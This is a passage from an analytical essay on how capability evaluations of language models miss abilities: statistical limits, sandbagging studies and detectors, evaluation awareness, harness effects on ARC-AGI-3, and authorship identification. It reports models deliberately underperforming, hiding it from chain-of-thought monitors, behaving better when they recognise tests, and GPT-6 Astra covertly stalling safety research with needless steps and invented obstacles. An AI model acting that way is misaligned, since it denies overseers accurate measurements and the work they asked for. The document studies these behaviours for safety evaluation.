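A model may also succeed at a task only occasionally. If it fails all of 100 independent attempts, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is about 3 per cent. This is the rate *r* at which 100 failures in a row would have a 5 per cent chance of happening, found by solving (1 − *r*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05. For *n* failed attempts, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

A true success rate of 1 per cent is well within that limit. A model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts in about 37 per cent of evaluations, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37. Over 1,000 uses after release, the same model would succeed about ten times on average, and the chance that it would never succeed is about one in 23,000.

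Testers need about 3,000 failed attempts to lower the upper limit on the success rate to one in 1,000. Running that many is easy for a short question but hard for a task that takes a model hours. The attempts also have to be independent and typical of later use, because 3,000 runs with one bad prompt only show how the model performs with that prompt.

How much a 1 per cent success rate matters depends on whether anyone can recognise the successes. A programmer who wants a faster program can time every version a model writes and keep the best, so an unreliable model is almost as useful to her as a reliable one, though more expensive. Someone who asks for a medical diagnosis 100 times would get about 99 wrong answers and one right one, with no way to tell which was right. Neither model *exhibits* the capability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, but a developer deciding whether to release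 the programmer's model would still want to know that it can sometimes write faster programs.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

The usual explanation of missed capabilities is that the testers did not try hard enough to draw them out. Mahran's single-author preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (October 2026) instead tries to prove how much any evaluator could establish from behaviour alone.

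The theory describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. The agent may be a human marker, an AI judge or the system under test. Inputs that look the same to the agent go into one group, and the groups form a partition, so every input belongs to exactly one group. The theory's one axiom is that an input can affect the agent's reply only through the group it belongs to, so the agent must reply in the same way to inputs it can't tell apart.

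Mahran's worked example uses 20 possible solutions to a problem. Each has reasoning that is either valid or flawed, and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten groups of two. It sends the system under test one solution at a time, and the system passes if it returns a solution that the evaluator can't distinguish from the original. Mahran calls this an echo test. Three systems take it:

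- One reads both the reasoning and the answer. Whatever it receives, it returns a solution with valid reasoning and the same final answer, and it passes all 20 times.
- One reads only the final answer. It returns exactly the same replies and also passes all 20 times.
- One reads only the final answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3. It gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and in 8, so it must fail on one or the other.

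The evaluator can catch the system that misreads 8s but has no way to learn that one of the others can judge reasoning. A system that misses a distinction the evaluator draws will fail once the evaluator tries both inputs, but a system that draws all the evaluator's distinctions can pass whether or not it can draw others. The test therefore gives a one-sided bound, a minimum for what the system can distinguish. The system that judges reasoning need not be hiding anything, and the evaluator cannot tell from its perfect score that the test was too coarse.

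Now suppose that the testers add a second evaluator, who reads only the reasoning. A system that can judge reasoning and cooperates will pass the joint test and reveal its ability. If it instead goes on returning valid reasoning every time, it fails on every flawed solution, exactly as a system that can't judge reasoning would, so it still appears to lack the ability. Mahran proves that, in general, if a system behaves exactly like a weaker one, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can distinguish them.

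The assumptions are strong:

- The same input always gets the same reply, so the system carries no memory from one question to the next. (Mahran counts the random seed behind a varied reply as part of the input.)
- Two inputs are either distinguishable or not, whereas real perception is a matter of degree.
- Someone tries every input, which is infeasible in practice.
- A system that wants to hide an ability knows how the evaluator sees things and can work out the right disguise. The proof shows that a disguise exists, not that any real system could find it.

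Randomness weakens the floor but does not remove it. If a system can't distinguish two inputs that need different answers and replies at random, it answers both correctly at most a quarter of the time. If the evaluator asks each question *m* times, the chance that the system answers correctly every time is at most one in 4<sup>*m*</sup>.

The bigger limitation is that a system can tell inputs apart without being competent. A program that only copies its input passes every echo test. Mahran acknowledges this and claims only that discrimination is necessary for competence. A system that can't tell a valid proof from a flawed one, for example, can't mark proofs. But a language model can usually copy its prompt, so by Mahran's definition it already draws the finest possible distinctions, and it gives wrong answers because it lacks something else. The half of the theorem that catches weak systems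 is therefore of little use for language models. The other half, that perfect imitation of a weaker system is undetectable from behaviour, is nearly true by definition. It is still useful because it shows that anyone who argues from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model was cooperating.

Asking a model whether it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) does not settle the question. According to Mahran, testing can refute a model that overstates its abilities but not one that understates them. Models' answers about themselves are also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model from Meta, wrongly answered yes to three, including one on whether it had been trained to imitate a weaker model. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes to six.

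Developers might instead try to train a model to be honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but not about sunshine. A system that reports what it believes gets the same marks in training as one that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true, but the two may give different answers about sunshine. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not establish how likely a dishonest system is, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models cooperate.

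### Recovering capabilities that researchers hid

To measure how well an elicitation method works, testers need a model that they know has the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models with their password locks, which made each model imitate a much weaker one unless it was given the password. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password, on programming problems, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code.

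On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others. Fine-tuning could also recover abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. Only the code explanations stayed well below the level the model reached with the password, probably because the model could not imitate the examples closely.

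The results were worse when the researchers lacked good examples. Examples written by a weaker model restored only part of the performance, however many the researchers used. When they had no good examples and could only reward correct answers (reinforcement learning), they recovered most of the ability in programming and code explanation but did badly in mathematics. Because the locked model was imitating one that was very poor at mathematics, it hardly ever produced a correct solution for them to reward. The need for good examples is a problem for testing very capable systems, because people can't write good examples of work that is beyond them.

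This problem is greater for an ability nobody has listed, since nobody will write examples of it. The transfer between subjects offers some hope that examples of one ability will bring out another. But when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a subject they had not locked, it did little to unlock the locked ones. The examples had to come from within the area where the model was underperforming.

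These locks may also be easier to break than anything that arises naturally, because the researchers added them to a finished model with a short round of training. When they instead trained tiny models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start, unlocking still succeeded but took two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a natural failure could depend on context in more complicated ways than a password, and that a real model might never produce the hidden behaviour during reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore measure sensitivity to one artificial kind of hidden capability, and that sensitivity is high when good examples exist.

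Prompting alone can sometimes reveal a hidden capability. Mahran describes a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues in which better prompts recovered multiple-choice performance from models that the researchers had locked to hide it. But for one of their models, only fine-tuning recovered its ability on a programming task.

### Models told to underperform

Ordinary models will sandbag when instructed to, without special training. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises work by van der Weij and colleagues, who found that leading models could do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their general performance. This shows that models can sandbag, but not that they do so without being asked.

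Such models let researchers test ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. Tice and colleagues introduced a method that adds random noise to a model's parameters. Noise normally makes a model worse, but if the model is underperforming on purpose, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying skill, which raises the score. According to Mahran, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark that Tice and colleagues tried with models instructed to underperform. This is consistent with Mahran's theorem, which covers only an unchanged model. Tice and colleagues cautioned that the effect might be weaker on harder benchmarks, where noise may damage the skill as easily as it disrupts the underperformance.

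Another method comes from clinical neuropsychologists, who use it to identify patients who feign impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to four-option questions gets about 25 per cent right by guessing. Someone who gets 5 per cent right must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform, but they did not score below chance. The models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A tester could look for that habit too, but *Option-Order Randomisation* points out that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

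Testers can also read a reasoning model's written working, called its chain of thought. Mahran describes an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel in which an AI monitor read the chains of thought and answers of models instructed to sandbag. The monitor missed 2 to 6 per cent of the attempts that lowered the score when the models did not know about the monitor, and 16 to 36 per cent when they knew and tried to hide the sandbagging. But trying to hide it made most models less successful at lowering their scores.

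Researchers have also trained probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), reviewing this work, reports that probes behave differently across models and transfer poorly between kinds of deception. *Propensities Please* (2026) identifies a difficulty that all of these methods face. A model that sandbags performs worse than it could have, and the testers may not know how well it could have performed.

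### Do ordinary models hold back unasked?

The evidence is much thinner for models that nobody trained or told to underperform. Mahran reports an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which the developers' instructions to Mistral Large, a commercial model, were to do its best. The model did worse after it came across a note that gave it a reason to do badly, and it returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a phrase about monitoring from its instructions. The experiment covered only one model, with a planted incentive, and two of the noise tests used only 30 school-level mathematics problems. Tice and colleagues did not establish why the model behaved as it did. Earlier work by Meinke and colleagues used a similar setting without giving the models a goal, and two Claude models appeared to underperform deliberately in pursuit of a goal they had picked up in training.

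A clearer case came from everyday work in August 2026, when OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest flagship model, was performing oddly poorly on AI safety research. It added unnecessary steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's 4 November report, one project on sabotage by models stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

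OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation presented it either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. A hidden checklist measured how much of the work Astra finished. It completed about 10 per cent of the items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, showed almost no difference. OpenAI then removed different runs to see what explained Astra's gap:

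| Runs that OpenAI left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs where the chain of thought stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs where the chain of thought showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

So searching the chain of thought for a decision to hold back would have explained very little of the shortfall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is too much caution, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the chain of thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who suggests that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger.

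This is the best evidence so far that a released model can score well below its ability without disclosing it, even when the model isn't scheming. A tester who had seen only the safety versions would have underestimated Astra by more than a third. Tests for dangerous capabilities are especially prone to this error because they cover subjects that a cautious model has learned to avoid. The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. In employees' ordinary use, Astra's chain of thought showed an explicit decision to hold back quietly in only 0.25 per cent of safety requests, compared with 0.11 per cent of requests for other AI research. OpenAI has not reported a similar comparison for biology or cybersecurity.

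OpenAI is also less able than it was to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, reports that Astra could change its chain of thought on instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. If Astra tried to sandbag covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it", according to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies it), quoted in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. OpenAI adds that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. These findings show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it usually does.

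### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute measures whether a model mentions a test without being asked (unprompted awareness) and whether it can distinguish evaluations from real use when asked (prompted awareness). The institute thinks that some awareness may be unavoidable, because nobody would yet give a model many of the dangerous tasks in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for measuring how easily models spot any given benchmark.

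Recent models often recognise tests. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which benchmark it was working on, a web-research test called BrowseComp. Later models show more awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far any awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The score reached the level that indicates such a connection in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. OpenAI's November system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2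 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and his review of Google's Gemini 4 Argon describes a large increase in that model too.

Counting how often models mention being tested would miss much of their test awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such remarks as a lower bound, since a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. This awareness has already deprived developers of information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested.

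Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, covert rule-breaking fell, but the models also became better at noticing tests. *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that they behaved well partly because they had noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's chain of thought changed the rate of covert actions. It also cites a similar experiment by Knecht and colleagues on openly available reasoning models, which found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results, citing other researchers' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition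 are separate abilities, so a model may have one without the other.

The newest models may have both. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and compared the models on a single task.

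The larger effects in these experiments concern conduct, such as cheating or secretly breaking rules. They show that a model can look better behaved in a test than it is, which is a different error from looking less able than it is. Mythos 5.2's 43 per cent is also inconclusive because, as cheema complains, Anthropic does not say in which direction awareness changed the model's choices or by how much. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. To check for hidden ability, a developer could do the same during a test of dangerous skills and see whether the score rises.

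## How much capability can a test setup miss?

Testers can measure what a setup misses by keeping the model fixed and changing only the software around it, called the harness. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same ARC-AGI-3 games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7 per cent in the first harness and 99.9 per cent in the second. In the second harness, Astra also used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of the levels, which no one could have known from the first result alone.

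### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and considered a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

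The score depends on how many moves the model makes. For each level, ARC Prize divides a typical successful person's number of moves by the model's and squares the result. If the person needs 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model gets 25 per cent for that level, and if it needs 100 it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A model that scores 30 per cent could therefore have finished all the games, rather than 30 per cent of them, with about 1.8 times as many moves as people need.

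Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 private for a competition. Official scores, including both of Astra's, come from the semi-private set.

### What the harnesses keep

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives the current grid and replies with a move and, optionally, notes for later turns. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could look back only at its moves and short notes and had to work out the game afresh each turn.

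The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold only about 42 grids. A model that learned a rule on move 5 and didn't write it down could lose both its reasoning and the evidence for the rule.

The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and replaces truncation with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

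| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The well-known figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are Astra's best results in the two harnesses, achieved at different levels of effort. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large at all six effort levels.

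The weaker setup also cost more at every effort level. At high effort, the Standard run cost $40,705 and the Provider Adapter run cost $18,817. Spending more on a test therefore does not guarantee a better measurement, because the money may go toward a model rediscovering things it has already worked out.

Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

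### Two settings and a misleading score

OpenAI had found the problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent in the official harness. When OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction, it scored 38.3 per cent with a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, so the two changes raised Sol's score from just over a quarter of the human average to about four-fifths.

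OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. Five days earlier, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had announced a record of 30.16 per cent for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. But ARC Prize later found the same pattern in its own tests of Astra on non-public games, which makes OpenAI's explanation much more credible. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet also accepted the settings as fair, because OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark and any customer can use them.

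Until then, people could easily attribute Sol's low score to the model itself. In the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asked how a model that could train another AI by itself could solve fewer than one in ten games that ordinary people beat with reasonable ease. He was referring to Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games, but that figure is not the share of games solved. The harness also turned out to be at least partly responsible for the low score, because it kept erasing the model's reasoning.

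After Astra's release, a widely repeated comparison made the opposite error. It set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, although, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the two figures come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, a difference of 55 points. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points, so on this benchmark changing the harness made about two-thirds as much difference as changing the model.

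### Which kind of help matters

ARC Prize changed two things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested memory more closely in *PRO-LONG*. They took a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) and added a log of every move and the resulting grid. On the public games, with a limit of 500 moves each, the log raised GPT-5.5's average score over five runs from 24.0 to 41.2 per cent.

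They then took away tools to see which ones the model needed to make use of the log:

| What GPT-5.5 could do with its files | Score |
|---|---|
| Read them | 23.1% |
| Also search them for patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

The largest gain came when GPT-5.5 could write programs to analyse the log. Having the log alone was not enough, because a log can run to more than 300,000 lines, far more than a model can usefully read at once.

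The log helped much more in some games than in others. In a maze where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 averaged 34.2 per cent without the log and scored 100 per cent in all five runs with it. In games where the current grid showed most of what the player needed, the model did well either way. Testers therefore can't correct for a poor harness by adding a fixed number of points to every score. A harness that barely affects scores on short questions may greatly lower them on a task that takes hundreds of steps. Many of the abilities that matter most for safety, such as breaking into a network, take many steps.

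Even the better harness did not reveal all of GPT-5.5's capability. When Fox and colleagues took the model's best result from five attempts at each game, its score rose from 41.2 to 60.1 per cent.

### The 99.95 per cent claim

The most dramatic claim comes from the makers of Strands, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in the Strands harness, compared with its official score of 30.16 per cent, and presents the difference as intelligence that goes unused without a harness.

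The two scores almost certainly come from different games. The Strands announcement doesn't name its task set, but it mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. Harness makers generally have to use the public games because, as *Schema* (2026) explains, ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use. The official score comes from the semi-private games, and ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because time was short. Subtracting one score from the other therefore doesn't measure what the harness contributed.

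It isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private games are easier. The benchmark's original paper describes the public games as materially easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description better.

Developers can also prepare for public games. To show this, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves. The Strands agent apparently did much more than replay moves, writing 734 scripts across the 25 games, but a near-perfect public score is weak evidence of how well an agent would play unfamiliar games.

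Strands Agents has published its code, so other people can check the result. Until someone does, the figure is a vendor's report about its own product, and ARC Prize does not verify such scores by default. Similar claims from other teams make it more plausible. NVIDIA reports that Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on the public set in its own harness, AVO, and that another system, VISTA, completed all 183 levels with the same model. NVIDIA warns against treating the gap between 30 per cent and its own score as a measure of AVO's contribution, and the same caution applies to Strands. The safest conclusion is that Opus 5 can finish the public games with suitable memory and tools, but it is unknown how much of its official shortfall came from the setup.

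### Earlier cases, and a common currency

Researchers had seen that setup could greatly affect results well before ARC-AGI-3. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The model could already do most of the arithmetic, but it often went wrong when it answered straight away.

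The GPT-4 Turbo result that Barnett and Thiergart use as their main example came two years later, on a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Naptime harness raised the model's success rate from 5 to 71 per cent by giving it tools like those of a human security researcher, including a debugger and a way to run Python. The further rise to 100 per cent came from repeated attempts instead of better tools.

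Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. If a benchmark score rises by *s* points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a better setup adds *g* points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10<sup>*g*/*s*</sup>

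Suppose ten times the training compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and a new harness adds 7 points without further training. The old model in the new harness then performs like a model trained with 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 5, times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold.

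The conversion holds only for a particular task, and it fails near the top of a benchmark, where extra training compute adds few points and *s* approaches zero. It is still useful for thinking about release decisions, because a developer may test a model carefully, release it, and then see users improve their harnesses until the model performs like a larger one that the developer never tested.

### Does a harness reveal a capability or add one?

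An obvious objection to all these results is that they came from the harness rather than the model. The program that replays human moves is the clearest case, since any model inside it would score 100 per cent. People can also put their own understanding of a game into a harness less directly, through instructions, strategies or a careful choice of tools.

Because of this objection, ARC Prize keeps specially built harnesses out of its official scores. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. In a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the model scored 0 with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that success with such a harness does not carry over to new games, and so reveals little about general intelligence. But the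 97.1 per cent score also shows that Opus 4.6 could perceive the first game and play it well, although a tester who had used only the bare interface would have recorded a zero.

The objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, which lets a model keep its earlier reasoning but contains no strategy for the games. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so the Standard harness removes something the models normally have. The human players had no notepads or computers, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer than the Standard harness to the conditions of the human test.

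PRO-LONG, the harness with the searchable log, is an intermediate case. Three of Fox and colleagues' results suggest that it mostly reveals capability:

- The prompt is only about 30 lines long. A rival harness with a prompt of around 600 lines, which tells the model how to build a simulation of each game, scored 45.1 per cent with GPT-5.5, not much more than PRO-LONG's 41.2.
- The log also helped in NetHack, an old dungeon game with very different rules. Over five consecutive games, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5 per cent with the log and 13.5 per cent without it.
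- Changing the model made a large difference. Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1 per cent when Fox and colleagues took the better of two runs, while GPT-5.5 reached only 60.1 per cent with the best of five. A harness that did all the work would have given them similar scores.

Access to Python makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to the model. In the two-block maze, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that described how the blocks moved and searched through possible routes, some more than 50 moves long. The model understood the puzzle and chose the method, but the computer carried out the search. ARC Prize sensibly describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

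These cases suggest a workable way to attribute a capability. It belongs to the model when the harness supplies only general conditions, such as memory of its own work, and the model supplies everything specific to the task. It belongs to the whole system when a tool does a substantial part of the task that the model could not do alone. When a person has put the solution into the harness, the credit belongs mainly to that person. This is close to Greenblatt and colleagues' rule that a reasonable prompt may ask for a translation but may not include the dictionary, and its boundaries are unclear in the same way.

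### Do newer models need less help?

If better models could make up for a poor setup, the problem would shrink by itself. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might happen as developers trained models to act on their own, though they called the prediction very uncertain. Telling a model to work step by step is already largely unnecessary, because reasoning models now do so without being asked. *ARC-AGI-3* expects other good ideas to move from external harnesses into companies' own products in the same way.

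The scores give some support to this view. GPT-5.5 scored just 0.4 per cent in the official test, and a few months later Astra reached 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness. More reasoning also narrowed Astra's gap between the harnesses from 80 points at low effort to 36 at maximum, so it partly made up for the lost memory. But developers may also have trained newer models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's record, which Anthropic had not explained. A model trained this way may need less help with that kind of game but still need as much help with other tasks.

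Other results point the other way. PRO-LONG's log added at least 15.7 points for each of the three models that Fox and colleagues compared in this way, including Fable 5, the newest. Astra was far stronger than Sol and still lost more than a third of its score in the Standard harness. One reason to expect this to continue is that a model trained to rely on retained reasoning may do worse in a setup that removes it, even though removing it would hardly have affected an older model. New models may stop needing old tricks but come to depend on new features, and an outside tester with a generic harness may not know which ones. OpenAI says that a harness that dropped reasoning had already produced a surprisingly low public score before Sol's result.

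### Which capability matters for risk

A minimal common harness is reasonable for comparing models or measuring how much a model can do without help, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether a model is safe to release. TNW overstates the contrast between the assembled system that scored 99.9 per cent and the model that OpenAI sells. Few users would choose to erase a model's reasoning after every step. The two settings that helped Sol are standard in ChatGPT and Codex, and developers who build on OpenAI's models can turn them on.

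For misuse, then, the relevant capability is that of the best system a determined user could build from the model and other tools, such as a debugger. Tools that an attacker could not obtain matter less. Because people keep building better harnesses after a model's release, a test that uses today's best harness can still underestimate this capability.

A system acting on its own could also build some of the missing parts itself. When ARC Prize ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness with permission to execute code, the testers supplied only a place to run code and a log, and the model wrote its own tools for each game as it played. In the maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Testing such a model without code execution measures it without the tools it would write for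 itself.

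## Have systems had capabilities that nobody was testing for?

ARC Prize initially scored GPT-6 Astra far too low, but it had at least built a test for the ability. The best-documented candidate for an unknown unknown is the ability to name the author of an anonymous text.

### Naming an anonymous author

By early 2024, a few people experimenting with GPT-4's base model had noticed it identifying them from their writing, an ability enthusiasts call "truesight". A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. The engineer Eric Drexler reportedly used it as a writing aid, and the character it was simulating kept insisting that the text was by Drexler. A programmer gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link with her name in it.

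It isn't clear that anyone kept records of either incident, but janus, a pseudonymous researcher, ran a test that others could repeat. janus gave the base model a forum comment followed by the words "comment by", and measured the probability it assigned to each possible next word. For a comment by the essayist Gwern Branwen, it gave his name about 92 per cent. For one by Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, it gave "Beth" about 6 per cent. A weaker base model gave Gwern's name about 66 times less probability, and Beth's about 576 times less. Gwern was easy to identify, since he had written more than 11,000 comments on the same forum.

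Some of the people discussing these cases argued that standard evaluations would miss such abilities, because evaluators mostly give assistant models well-defined tasks and developers train assistants to avoid bold guesses. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark of the ability, also suggests that later training may suppress what a model could say about an author. But another forum member gave Gwern's comment to the public chat version of GPT-4, which named him in all ten attempts. An ordinary prompt was enough, so evaluators could have found this ability by testing for it.

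Scholars have long tried to identify authors by their style, and one forum member had already tried using GPT-3 to identify who wrote tweets, with some success. Gwern started a bibliography on the subject, *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), 14 months after GPT-4 finished training. Models' ability to identify authors was therefore an unknown unknown for most people, but not all.

Models' ability to identify a writer from their prose became much more widely known in April 2026. The journalist Kelsey Piper keeps private tests for new models, including one where she pastes in her own unpublished writing and asks who wrote it. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) says she announced on 17 April that a model had passed. Piper's article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125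 words of a draft column. The model also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. A friend got the same result on his own computer, so the model probably wasn't using information from her account.

Opus 4.7 failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes named other members of their circle. Piper thought its explanations were often nonsense. For example, it claimed that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed.

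Piper's result has less impressive explanations. A reader suggested that the model had learned from earlier posts that Piper plays this guessing game, which would make her a good guess whenever someone asks it to name an author. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, notes that Piper is well known in a particular niche and typifies its style, so a model might name her for any text that resembles it. Neither explanation fits Stevens (2026) as well. In *Claude knows who you are*, he describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities. Claude denied knowing who he was when he asked, but it reliably identified him from his writing. An evaluator who relied on what the model said about itself would have recorded that it lacked the ability.

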